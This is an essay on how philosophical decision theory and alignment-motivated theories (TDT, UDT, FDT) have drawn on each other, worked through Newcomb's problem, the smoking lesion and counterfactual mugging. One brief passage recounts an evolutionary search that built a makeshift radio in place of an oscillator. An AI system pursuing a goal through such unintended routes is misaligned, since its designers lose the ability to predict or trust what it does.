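# What academic philosophical decision theory and alignment-motivated decision theory have taken from each other

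## Newcomb's problem, the standard theories and the two groups of researchers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the largest sum. Most decision theorists accept some form of this rule but disagree about which probabilities to use. An act can be good evidence for something it does not cause, and it is not obvious whether such evidence should count in the act's favour.

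In Newcomb-like problems, the outcome is correlated with your choice although your choice does not cause it, typically because someone has predicted what you will do. Two groups work on these problems. Academic decision theorists, who are philosophers studying rational choice in universities, have written about them since 1969. Alignment researchers took them up in the late 2000s, because they wanted to understand or design advanced AI and expected it to meet predictors and copies of itself. According to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), many people in the community around the alignment forum LessWrong had long taken one of the community's own theories very seriously, while academic decision theorists had not, and had said little in public about why.

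### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick included it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. You stand in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already guessed which you will do. Before leaving, she put the million in box B if she predicted that you would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

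| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability and that both of his boxes were opaque. Later writers added the percentage and the transparent box for convenience.

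The argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor foresaw, as each column of the table shows. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one. The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand.

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning fails in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the state of the world does not depend on the act, and in Newcomb's problem it is unclear what "depend" should mean. Your choice is strong evidence about what is in box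 B, but it cannot change what is there.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over what it is. According to Slate, readers who wrote to Martin Gardner's magazine column about the puzzle favoured taking one box by five to two.

### Two ways of working it out

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

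EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, V(a, s) is the value of doing *a* when *s* holds, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* conditional on *a*, that is, how likely you would think *s* if you learned that you had done *a*. Here there are two states, box B full and box B empty. With a 99% reliable predictor the sums are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

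Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum at one point. It is a slip, and they have $990,000 when the same sum comes up again.)

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability *r*, one-boxing is worth *r* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *r* is above 0.5005. MacAskill also points out that a predictor who does better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. This largely answers the objection that nobody could predict people with 99% accuracy.

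Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best. In its simplest version the formula replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

CDT(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × V(a, s)

"*a* □→ *s*" means "if I were to do *a*, *s* would be the case". Your act has no influence on box B, so the probability *p* that it would be full if you took one box is also the probability that it would be full if you took two.

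One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. An agent who knows she follows CDT will expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both boxes, so her *p* will be about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000. A follower of EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, but values one-boxing at $990,000. They differ only on the value of one-boxing, because they disagree about whether someone who is almost certain to take both boxes should, when she imagines taking one, also imagine a different prediction.

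Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT with causal graphs, a notation they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A graph shows which variables cause which. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the variable for the act directly, recalculates the variables it affects and leaves everything else as it was. The act does not affect the contents of box B, so two-boxing again wins by $1,000. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, which presents their work to an academic audience, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek turned the graphs back into conditionals and said that the change made no difference for his purposes.

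### How philosophers came to divide

When Nozick published, the decision theory most philosophers knew was Richard Jeffrey's, which uses the EDT formula of weighting payoffs by their probability conditional on the act. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick framed the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance.

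In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed computing expected utility with probabilities of conditionals. This removes the conflict between the expected utility rule and dominance, because both then favour taking two boxes. Gibbard and Harper developed and published the suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They distinguished how welcome the news of an act would be from how effective the act would be in getting the agent what she wants, two quantities that earlier writers had conflated. They argued that a rational agent maximises the second. Philosophers who agreed with them became the causal camp, and those who kept using conditional probabilities became the evidential camp.

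Stalnaker's formula has a weakness where chance is involved. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a $1 bet on a coin toss for which you must pay $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took it, I would lose $99" and "if I took it, I would lose $100" are both false, both get probability zero, and the formula puts the value of this terrible bet at zero. Lewis's version of 1981 avoids the trouble by moving causation into the states. He had the agent consider "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does:

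CDT(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a, K)

In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two such hypotheses, that box B is full whatever I do and that it is empty whatever I do. The arithmetic with *p* is unchanged.

James Joyce's 1999 book generalised the theory again. Joyce also proved a representation theorem that covers both the causal and the evidential theory. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. In Joyce's view, the two camps agree on how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which the agent should judge what would follow from an act.

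Gallow shows that all these versions of CDT coincide under fairly mild assumptions, so we lose little by treating CDT as one theory when we discuss Newcomb's problem.

Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich and, more recently, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden have argued for one-boxing, mainly on the ground that one-boxers do better. Causal decision theorists reply that the case is odd because someone has chosen to reward irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may also concede that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, while still holding that the act of taking one box is irrational.

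According to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a 2020 survey of professional philosophers found that 39.0% favored taking two boxes and 31.2% favored taking one. Two-boxing, the causal answer, led but fell well short of a consensus, and close to a third of respondents took neither side.

### Why alignment researchers wanted a theory of their own

The second group formed around the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares worked at MIRI, while others, such as Wei Dai, took part through LessWrong.

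Their reasons are clearest in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). A system much more intelligent than people could do enormous damage with one bad decision, and good test results would provide little reassurance, since the system may later face situations its programmers never imagined. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment in which researchers ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates. Instead of producing an oscillator, the search turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein argued that to trust a system under such conditions, its builders need to know why its way of deciding is a good one. That requires an exact statement of what the best decision is, even if no machine could ever fully compute it.

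They did not think that EDT or CDT supplied it, partly because an AI is an unusual sort of agent. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI that has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and to consider how they would choose the output they must produce.

An agent that can read its own source code may be unable to compare its options. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent can work out from its code that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero. The value of the $5 conditional on taking it is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the agent cannot compare it with the $10. People seldom know themselves well enough to have this problem, but a deterministic program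 that can read itself might.

A program can also interact with copies of itself. Soares and Fallenstein take two identical programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent following CDT treats the copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

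Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in 1979, had already observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player. Philosophers use the twin to separate two theories, but for someone designing software that anyone can duplicate, it is closer to a situation the software will actually face.

The other party also doesn't have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein mention programmers who know a system well enough to predict its moves with 90% accuracy. If the other player matches your move nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2 on the evidential sum, but defecting is still better by 1 on the causal sum.

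Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent following CDT would repair only some of these failures, which answers the natural objection that an intelligent system would notice them and repair itself. Their argument is probably the best reason they give for settling decision theory before the system exists. Suppose a CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and set it against the copy. It expects to get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If the copying has already happened, the agent regards its copy as causally separate, sees nothing to gain from changing itself, and leaves its code alone. A CDT agent therefore repairs itself only for problems that begin after the repair, and anyone who holds its original source code can put it into a problem that began earlier.

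The argument is about what kind of agent to build, so a philosopher who thinks two-boxing is rational can accept every step of it and agree that nobody should build an agent that two-boxes.

Three proposals came out of this work. Dai posted updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) at length in 2010, after sketching it on the forum. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 and revised it in 2018.

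### Referees and comment threads

Academic decision theorists publish mainly in refereed journals, along with books and edited collections. Before a journal accepts a paper, one or more specialists read it and send the editor a report, which is shared with the author but not normally made public. The author then revises the paper or submits it to another journal. Much discussion also takes place privately before submission. Stalnaker's idea circulated in correspondence for years, and Gibbard and Harper were circulating a draft in January 1976, two years before their paper was published.

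LessWrong readers were publicly debating TDT, and building a rival to it, before there was a paper to cite. Dai opened his post by saying that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, so he would try to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own. He then asked why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that the theory was mostly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about logical or mathematical facts. Yudkowsky (2009) answered in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with a list of the main ideas, and warned that a proper explanation would take a small book.

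Longer pieces usually came out as institute reports. Soares and Fallenstein first issued their paper as a MIRI technical report, and a shorter version went to a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. Armstrong also issued *Anthropic Decision Theory* as a report, through an institute at Oxford. The website Arbital published an *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which was addressed to academic philosophers but did not appear in their journals.

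Peer review and forum discussion miss different kinds of error. A referee can hold a paper back until the author has dealt with the existing literature, but readers see neither the referee's misjudgements nor the good objections. On a forum, anyone can read an objection and judge the reply, but nobody can make the author reply, and an author may go for years without hearing from a specialist.

On two occasions, philosophers brought their criticism to alignment researchers. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, posted on his blog a report he had written as a journal referee. He does not normally do this, but made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their account had a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy. MacAskill posted his critique as a note on LessWrong, at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman,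 and apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper would be. The note already contains a reply to a point that Demski had raised with him in a comment, an exchange that might have taken a year or more in a journal.

Because the two groups have such different habits, judging when one has taken something from the other requires care. A citation is the easiest sign to find and the weakest. Demski and Garrabrant cite Nozick and Gibbard and Harper alongside forum posts, which shows little more than that they knew where the problem came from. Reusing an example is slightly stronger evidence, since somebody must have found it worth working through. Answering an argument is stronger still, because the person answering has to state the other side's reasoning and then either find a fault in it or concede. The strongest evidence is adoption, where a philosopher defends one of the alignment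 theories as correct, or an alignment researcher builds on a philosopher's result, as Yudkowsky and Soares did with Joyce's representation theorem. Resemblance alone does not count, because people can reach the same idea independently, as Soares and Fallenstein say Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn did with one of the central ideas.

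## The smoking lesion and timeless decision theory

Apart from Newcomb's problem, alignment researchers first took from philosophy a second kind of example and a question about it. Nozick's 1969 article also contained two cases in which an act is evidence of something bad that it cannot affect. In those cases it seems clear that you should ignore the evidence and do whatever leaves you better off either way. Nozick asked people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to explain how it differs from these cases. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky praised the question, complained that later writers had often overlooked it, and offered TDT partly as an answer.

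Philosophers have told this kind of story in several ways. In Gibbard and Harper's version, King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic kings tend to do this and also tend to be overthrown, but sending for the woman does not cause the overthrow. The best-known version is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980).

### A lesion in place of a predictor

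In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm. It is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Her expected payoffs are:

| | She has the lesion | She does not |
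|---|---|---|
| She smokes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| She refrains | $10,000 | $990,000 |

Smoking is $1,000 better in each column, just as taking both boxes was. To apply EDT we also need to know how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose that 90% of people who smoke have it, and 10% of people who refrain. Then the EDT values are:

Smoking: 0.9 × $11,000 + 0.1 × $991,000 = $109,000

Refraining: 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $990,000 = $892,000

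So EDT advises her not to smoke. On these payoffs, it would do so even if the lesion were only just over a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the act reveals the lesion completely, which gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem.

Under CDT, the probability of the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining whatever that probability is. At 0.5, for example, smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000. Most people agree with CDT here. An agent who refrains gives up a pleasure to get good news about her arteries, which are in the same state either way. David Lewis called this "managing the news."

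Causal decision theorists then use the example to argue against one-boxing. Gibbard and Harper held that the two problems have the same structure, so a consistent agent must either smoke and take both boxes or refrain and take one. On their view, if refraining from smoking is silly, then taking only one box is too.

Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because readers find it hard to set aside the fact that smoking causes cancer. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. The story also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers, which cannot be averages of these figures, but the inconsistency doesn't affect the argument. Chewing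 is the right choice because it lowers the risk of death whether or not you have the gene. A friend who heard that you had started would still be alarmed, because chewing is evidence that you have the gene.

### Binding yourself in advance

Yudkowsky wanted to chew the gum and take one box, so he had to find a difference between the problems. The first argument that they differ is about binding. Suppose someone offers to bind a CDT agent to taking only box B, before the predictor makes its prediction. With a 99% reliable predictor, she expects $990,000 if she accepts and $11,000 if she does not, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the offer. Now suppose someone offers to bind her never to smoke, before any cancer has developed. She would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure without lowering her risk, so she turns the offer down. CDT recommends the dominant act in both problems at the time of choice,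 but it gives opposite advice about binding.

The philosopher Simon Burgess had already published on this contrast in 2004. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him for it, but Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not, so Yudkowsky probably found the argument independently. He and Burgess also drew different conclusions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess accepts that a rational agent may want to bind herself to an act that it would later be rational for her to refuse.

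A causal decision theorist can reply that this is consistent, because she can cause the predictor to fill the box only if she binds herself early. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and answered with a new case, Newcomb's Soda, in which it is EDT that changes its advice.

An EDT agent is about to drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. People who drink the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. After drinking, the agent values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit to a flavor before drinking, her choice would be no evidence about which soda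 she was going to get. She would then value vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000, so she would commit to vanilla.

She could defend the switch by saying that the choice carried different news at the two times. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor excuse, since her payoff is the same no matter when she decides. But if we reject it, we should also reject the CDT agent's excuse that her choice had different effects at the two times.

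The parity depends on judging a choice by what the agent ends up with, however she came by it, and causal decision theorists do not accept that standard. Yudkowsky admitted that the standard still needed an argument, and at this stage claimed only that the two problems differ in structure. The binding argument supports that claim, but it does not show that someone who failed to bind herself should take one box.

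Yudkowsky also tried both puzzles on a small sample of four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and chose vanilla, a pair of answers that neither CDT nor EDT gives, though one of the three first said chocolate. The fourth took both boxes and chose vanilla.

### A node for the computation

TDT is meant to explain the difference. It starts from a gap in Pearl's causal graphs, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both machines but have not worked out the product yourself. You know only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

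Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to do the same calculation, and you think two answers are equally likely. In an ordinary causal graph, their displays are independent once you know the full physical state of both machines, so you should give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing the first answer and Neptune the second. That is too high, because two working calculators doing the same calculation will agree. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic, and he warns against picturing it as an object that acts on the machines.

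The next step is to treat the agent's own decision as the result of a calculation. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, a node *C* stands for the output of the computation by which she decides. One arrow runs from *C* to her act, and another to the predictor's simulation of her, which settles what goes into box B. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that *C* has that option as its output. In the notation used for the other theories:

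TDT(a) = Σ P(s | C = a) × V(a, s)

Yudkowsky gives the rule only in words. The paper promises a formal version and ends without one.

With a 99% reliable predictor, supposing that *C* outputs "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full. TDT therefore gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and recommends taking one. In the smoking lesion, no arrow runs from *C* to the lesion. The lesion may influence which computation a person runs, but it cannot change what a given computation outputs. Supposing that *C* outputs "smoke" does not change the probability of the lesion, so smoking is $1,000 better under TDT, as it is under CDT. Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick is that the prediction depends on the output of your computation and the lesion does not.

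The best argument for drawing the graph this way concerns consistency. Suppose a causal decision theorist, Bob, has watched a thousand people play Newcomb's game. When the next player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his choice is not connected to the box's contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case. Bob could reply that the first graph is for forecasting and the second for choosing, and that only someone who is choosing needs to separate what an act causes from what it indicates. He would still have to explain why it is wrong to choose using the graph that forecasts better.

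The method is less tidy when the predictor does not run an exact copy of the agent. In that case, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and adds a probability of error, a fix the paper describes as somewhat ad hoc.

### The urge to smoke

Several philosophers deny that EDT fails in the lesion case. Their main argument is the "tickle defence", which alignment researchers usually credit to Ellery Eells (1984). The lesion makes people love smoking, so an agent who has it will feel the urge to smoke, or "tickle", before she decides anything. If the lesion affects her choice only through the urge, then once she has noticed the urge, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

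Suppose that 90% of people who feel the urge to smoke have the lesion. For an agent who feels it, the probability of the lesion is 0.9 whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, smoking is still worth $109,000, but the value of refraining falls from $892,000 to $108,000, so EDT recommends smoking. EDT and CDT can disagree only if some influence on her choice that is linked to what she cares about remains hidden from her.

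An agent might be bad at introspection, and the desires in Newcomb's Soda are unconscious by design. Eells also had an answer for such cases, the "meta-tickle" defence. The agent reaches a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders, repeating this until her decision is stable. Yudkowsky objected that the process is complicated and may never settle.

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory Nozick had set against dominance, proposed a different repair in 1983. He separated deciding on an act from performing it, and asked agents to choose only "ratifiable" acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, performing it looks at least as good as performing anything else. Suppose the agent has decided to refrain, and that this decision puts the probability of the lesion at 0.1. Refraining is then worth $892,000 and smoking after all is worth $893,000,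 so refraining is not ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so smoking is ratifiable.

Huw Price and Arif Ahmed have also defended EDT. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, they argued convincingly that a medical case of this kind would have to be highly unusual. The disease or its cause would have to influence people's choices without acting through any wish, feeling or reason they could notice while deciding.

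These defences were a problem for anyone who wanted to take one box, because they also ruled out that choice. Suppose an agent has decided to take one box and therefore thinks it 99% likely to be full. One box is then worth $990,000 and both are worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable either. Eells likewise concluded that an EDT agent who used the meta-tickle defence would take both boxes. As Yudkowsky notes, most decision theorists of the time thought two-boxing was right, so they counted this in the defence's favour.

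### What alignment researchers made of the defence

Yudkowsky knew of the objection but set it aside. The 2010 paper explains both versions of the tickle defence and cites Eells and Jeffrey, and Yudkowsky planned to add some steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability to TDT. Yudkowsky complained that the defence does not give the desired answers to both the gum problem and Newcomb's problem. An agent could apply it only to the gum problem, but she would need a reason for treating the two differently.

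In the same paper, Yudkowsky admits that if everyone reasoned causally, or used EDT with the tickle defence, they would all chew gum as soon as the research came out, and chewing would stop being evidence of the gene. To preserve the correlation, he had to imagine that humans had evolved to follow EDT without the defence, and that the gene made its carriers decide by some other method.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the tickle defence and ratification each yield a version of EDT that smokes, but they say that this version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and that the lesion still points to a basic weakness in EDT. Later they concede much more. When they write the problem out in full, the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and they agree with Eells that this is contrived. They also say the case is unfair to EDT, since nobody in a population of EDT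 agents would smoke and so there would be no correlation. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the paper. In the abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares list the smoking lesion among the problems where FDT does better than EDT. In an early section, they also use it against the charge that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality, arguing that EDT's failure with the lesion is separate evidence that EDT is irrational. They later largely give up this argument.

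Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT over simple medical cases despite Ahmed's and Price's work. Some of the wording he quotes differs from the version now online, so he probably refereed a different manuscript, which may have lacked the concession. But he was right about the gap in their coverage of the literature. They cite Ahmed as a critic of CDT, but on the lesion they answer Eells and Jeffrey.

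Benya Fallenstein, who wrote with Soares on idealised decision theory, gave a reason for taking the tickle defence more seriously when the agent is a machine: an AI system would know its own utility function, and so would already know whether it valued smoking. Fallenstein called this an AI-centred version of the defence and had long been uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as the case against EDT. Fallenstein and Soares looked for a better case, and replaced the lesion with their XOR Blackmail, in which an EDT agent still pays up despite having perfect self-knowledge.

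Forum members nevertheless kept returning to the lesion. In "Smoking Lesion Steelman", Abram Demski tried to build the strongest version of the problem, which required an agent that was ignorant about itself. *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to a series of posts, describes a change of mind that began in mid-2017 and led to rejecting every argument that had seemed to favour CDT and arguing that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the most important cases.

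The philosophers' names appear only occasionally in these discussions. Fallenstein quotes Lewis on managing the news, and a forum reply about XOR Blackmail points readers to Ahmed and Price. A person could reach the tickle defence without any of them. In *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum member reasoned that cancer is correlated with enjoying smoking rather than with the act, concluded that EDT, like CDT, probably recommends smoking, and then learned that the argument already had a name. In *Is EDT correct?*, another member assumed the defence was right and asked whether EDT still gets anything wrong. The poster tried a counterexample in which a law of physics influences both the decision to chew gum and the number of planets in the universe, but thought it failed.

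## Updateless decision theory and its academic counterparts

An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her computation, but she relies on her beliefs at the moment of choice. Some LessWrong members came to think she should instead act on the beliefs she started with, even after new evidence arrives. Dai built updateless decision theory (UDT) around that idea in 2009. Philosophers had been working on related ideas since the 1980s, and one of them had already submitted a paper containing a theory very similar to Dai's.

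### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

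Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin came up tails, paying simply loses you $100. This makes the case harder than Newcomb's problem, where someone who takes one box can expect to find a million dollars in it. Here the person who pays gets nothing and knows it.

If you had heard about the game in advance, you could have committed to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

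One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had just explained that you would get no $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The reader argued that if you want to be someone who acts a certain way in a situation, you had better act that way when it comes up. Another reader replied that the coin had already landed, so the two outcomes were no longer equally likely. Causal decision theorists separate the disposition from the act in the same way in Newcomb's problem.

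Nesov may not have been the first to think of the problem. A commenter pointed to a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran describes a similar case by Joshua Von Korff. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Von Korff had apparently also devised a rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion, the answers Yudkowsky wanted from TDT.

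### How UDT works

Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* five months after Nesov's post and used counterfactual mugging as his first example. He had started thinking in this direction because of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you can infer from existing and from being the particular observer you are.

Dai's agent, an AI with source code *S* and input *X*, treats the world as a program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. If it is unsure which program the world is, it weights the possible programs by probability. For each possible output, it works out how these programs would run if *S* produced that output on *X*, and it chooses the output with the best expected result. The choice therefore determines what happens wherever *S* runs on *X*, including inside a predictor's simulation, and wherever a differently written but logically equivalent program runs. No agent can foresee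 all the logical consequences of its output, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition" module that estimates them, and left open how it would work.

The theory is called updateless because Dai's agent keeps its starting probabilities when it sees evidence. An ordinary Bayesian agent who sees a coin land tails, by contrast, lowers the probability of heads to zero and rescales the rest. Dai's agent uses its input to identify which question it is answering, and it may ignore programs that its answer cannot affect, but it never rules out a possibility merely because it has seen evidence against it.

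Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. (He swapped the sides of the coin; the description here keeps Nesov's.) On tails, the program runs *S* and takes the $100 if *S* outputs "give $100". On heads, it runs the predictor on *S* and adds $10,000 if the predictor foresees that output. With a perfect predictor the sums are:

Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

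Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. An AI that has already seen tails does exactly the same sums, so it pays.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its policy gives different outputs for different histories, although the probabilities it uses to judge policies never change. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores more for accurate predictions. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left, as a Bayesian would, so after one red ball has come out the AI says 4/9.

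The original version chose an output for one input at a time, which Dai soon recognised as a bug. Suppose Omega makes two copies of you, numbers them 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. In February 2010, Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised rule as

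EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, *E* is a way the programs might run, U(E) is the value of their running that way, and M(f, E) is how likely *E* is, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best *f* without looking at its input, and then looks up *f*'s output for that input.

### Philosophers on keeping to a plan

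Philosophers came to similar questions by studying cooperation and planning. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. "Straightforward maximisers" do whatever is best for themselves in each choice. "Constrained maximisers" cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, as long as they gain from the arrangement.

Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the two identical programs earlier: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 when one exploits the other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and is exploited. The expected payoffs are:

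Constrained: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

Straightforward: 1 + 2 × r × q

If half the population are constrained maximisers, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, constrained maximisers average 1.4 and straightforward maximisers 1.1. Other people's ability to judge your character plays the role of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and also to perform the acts this disposition calls for. The second conclusion is the controversial one, because each of those acts leaves the agent worse off at the time than an alternative would.

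Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is about agents who make a series of choices. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she would carry out anyway. A "resolute" agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and keeps to it, even at points where she would have chosen differently without it. McClennen used resolute choice partly to defend people who do not maximise expected utility, and who can otherwise make a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

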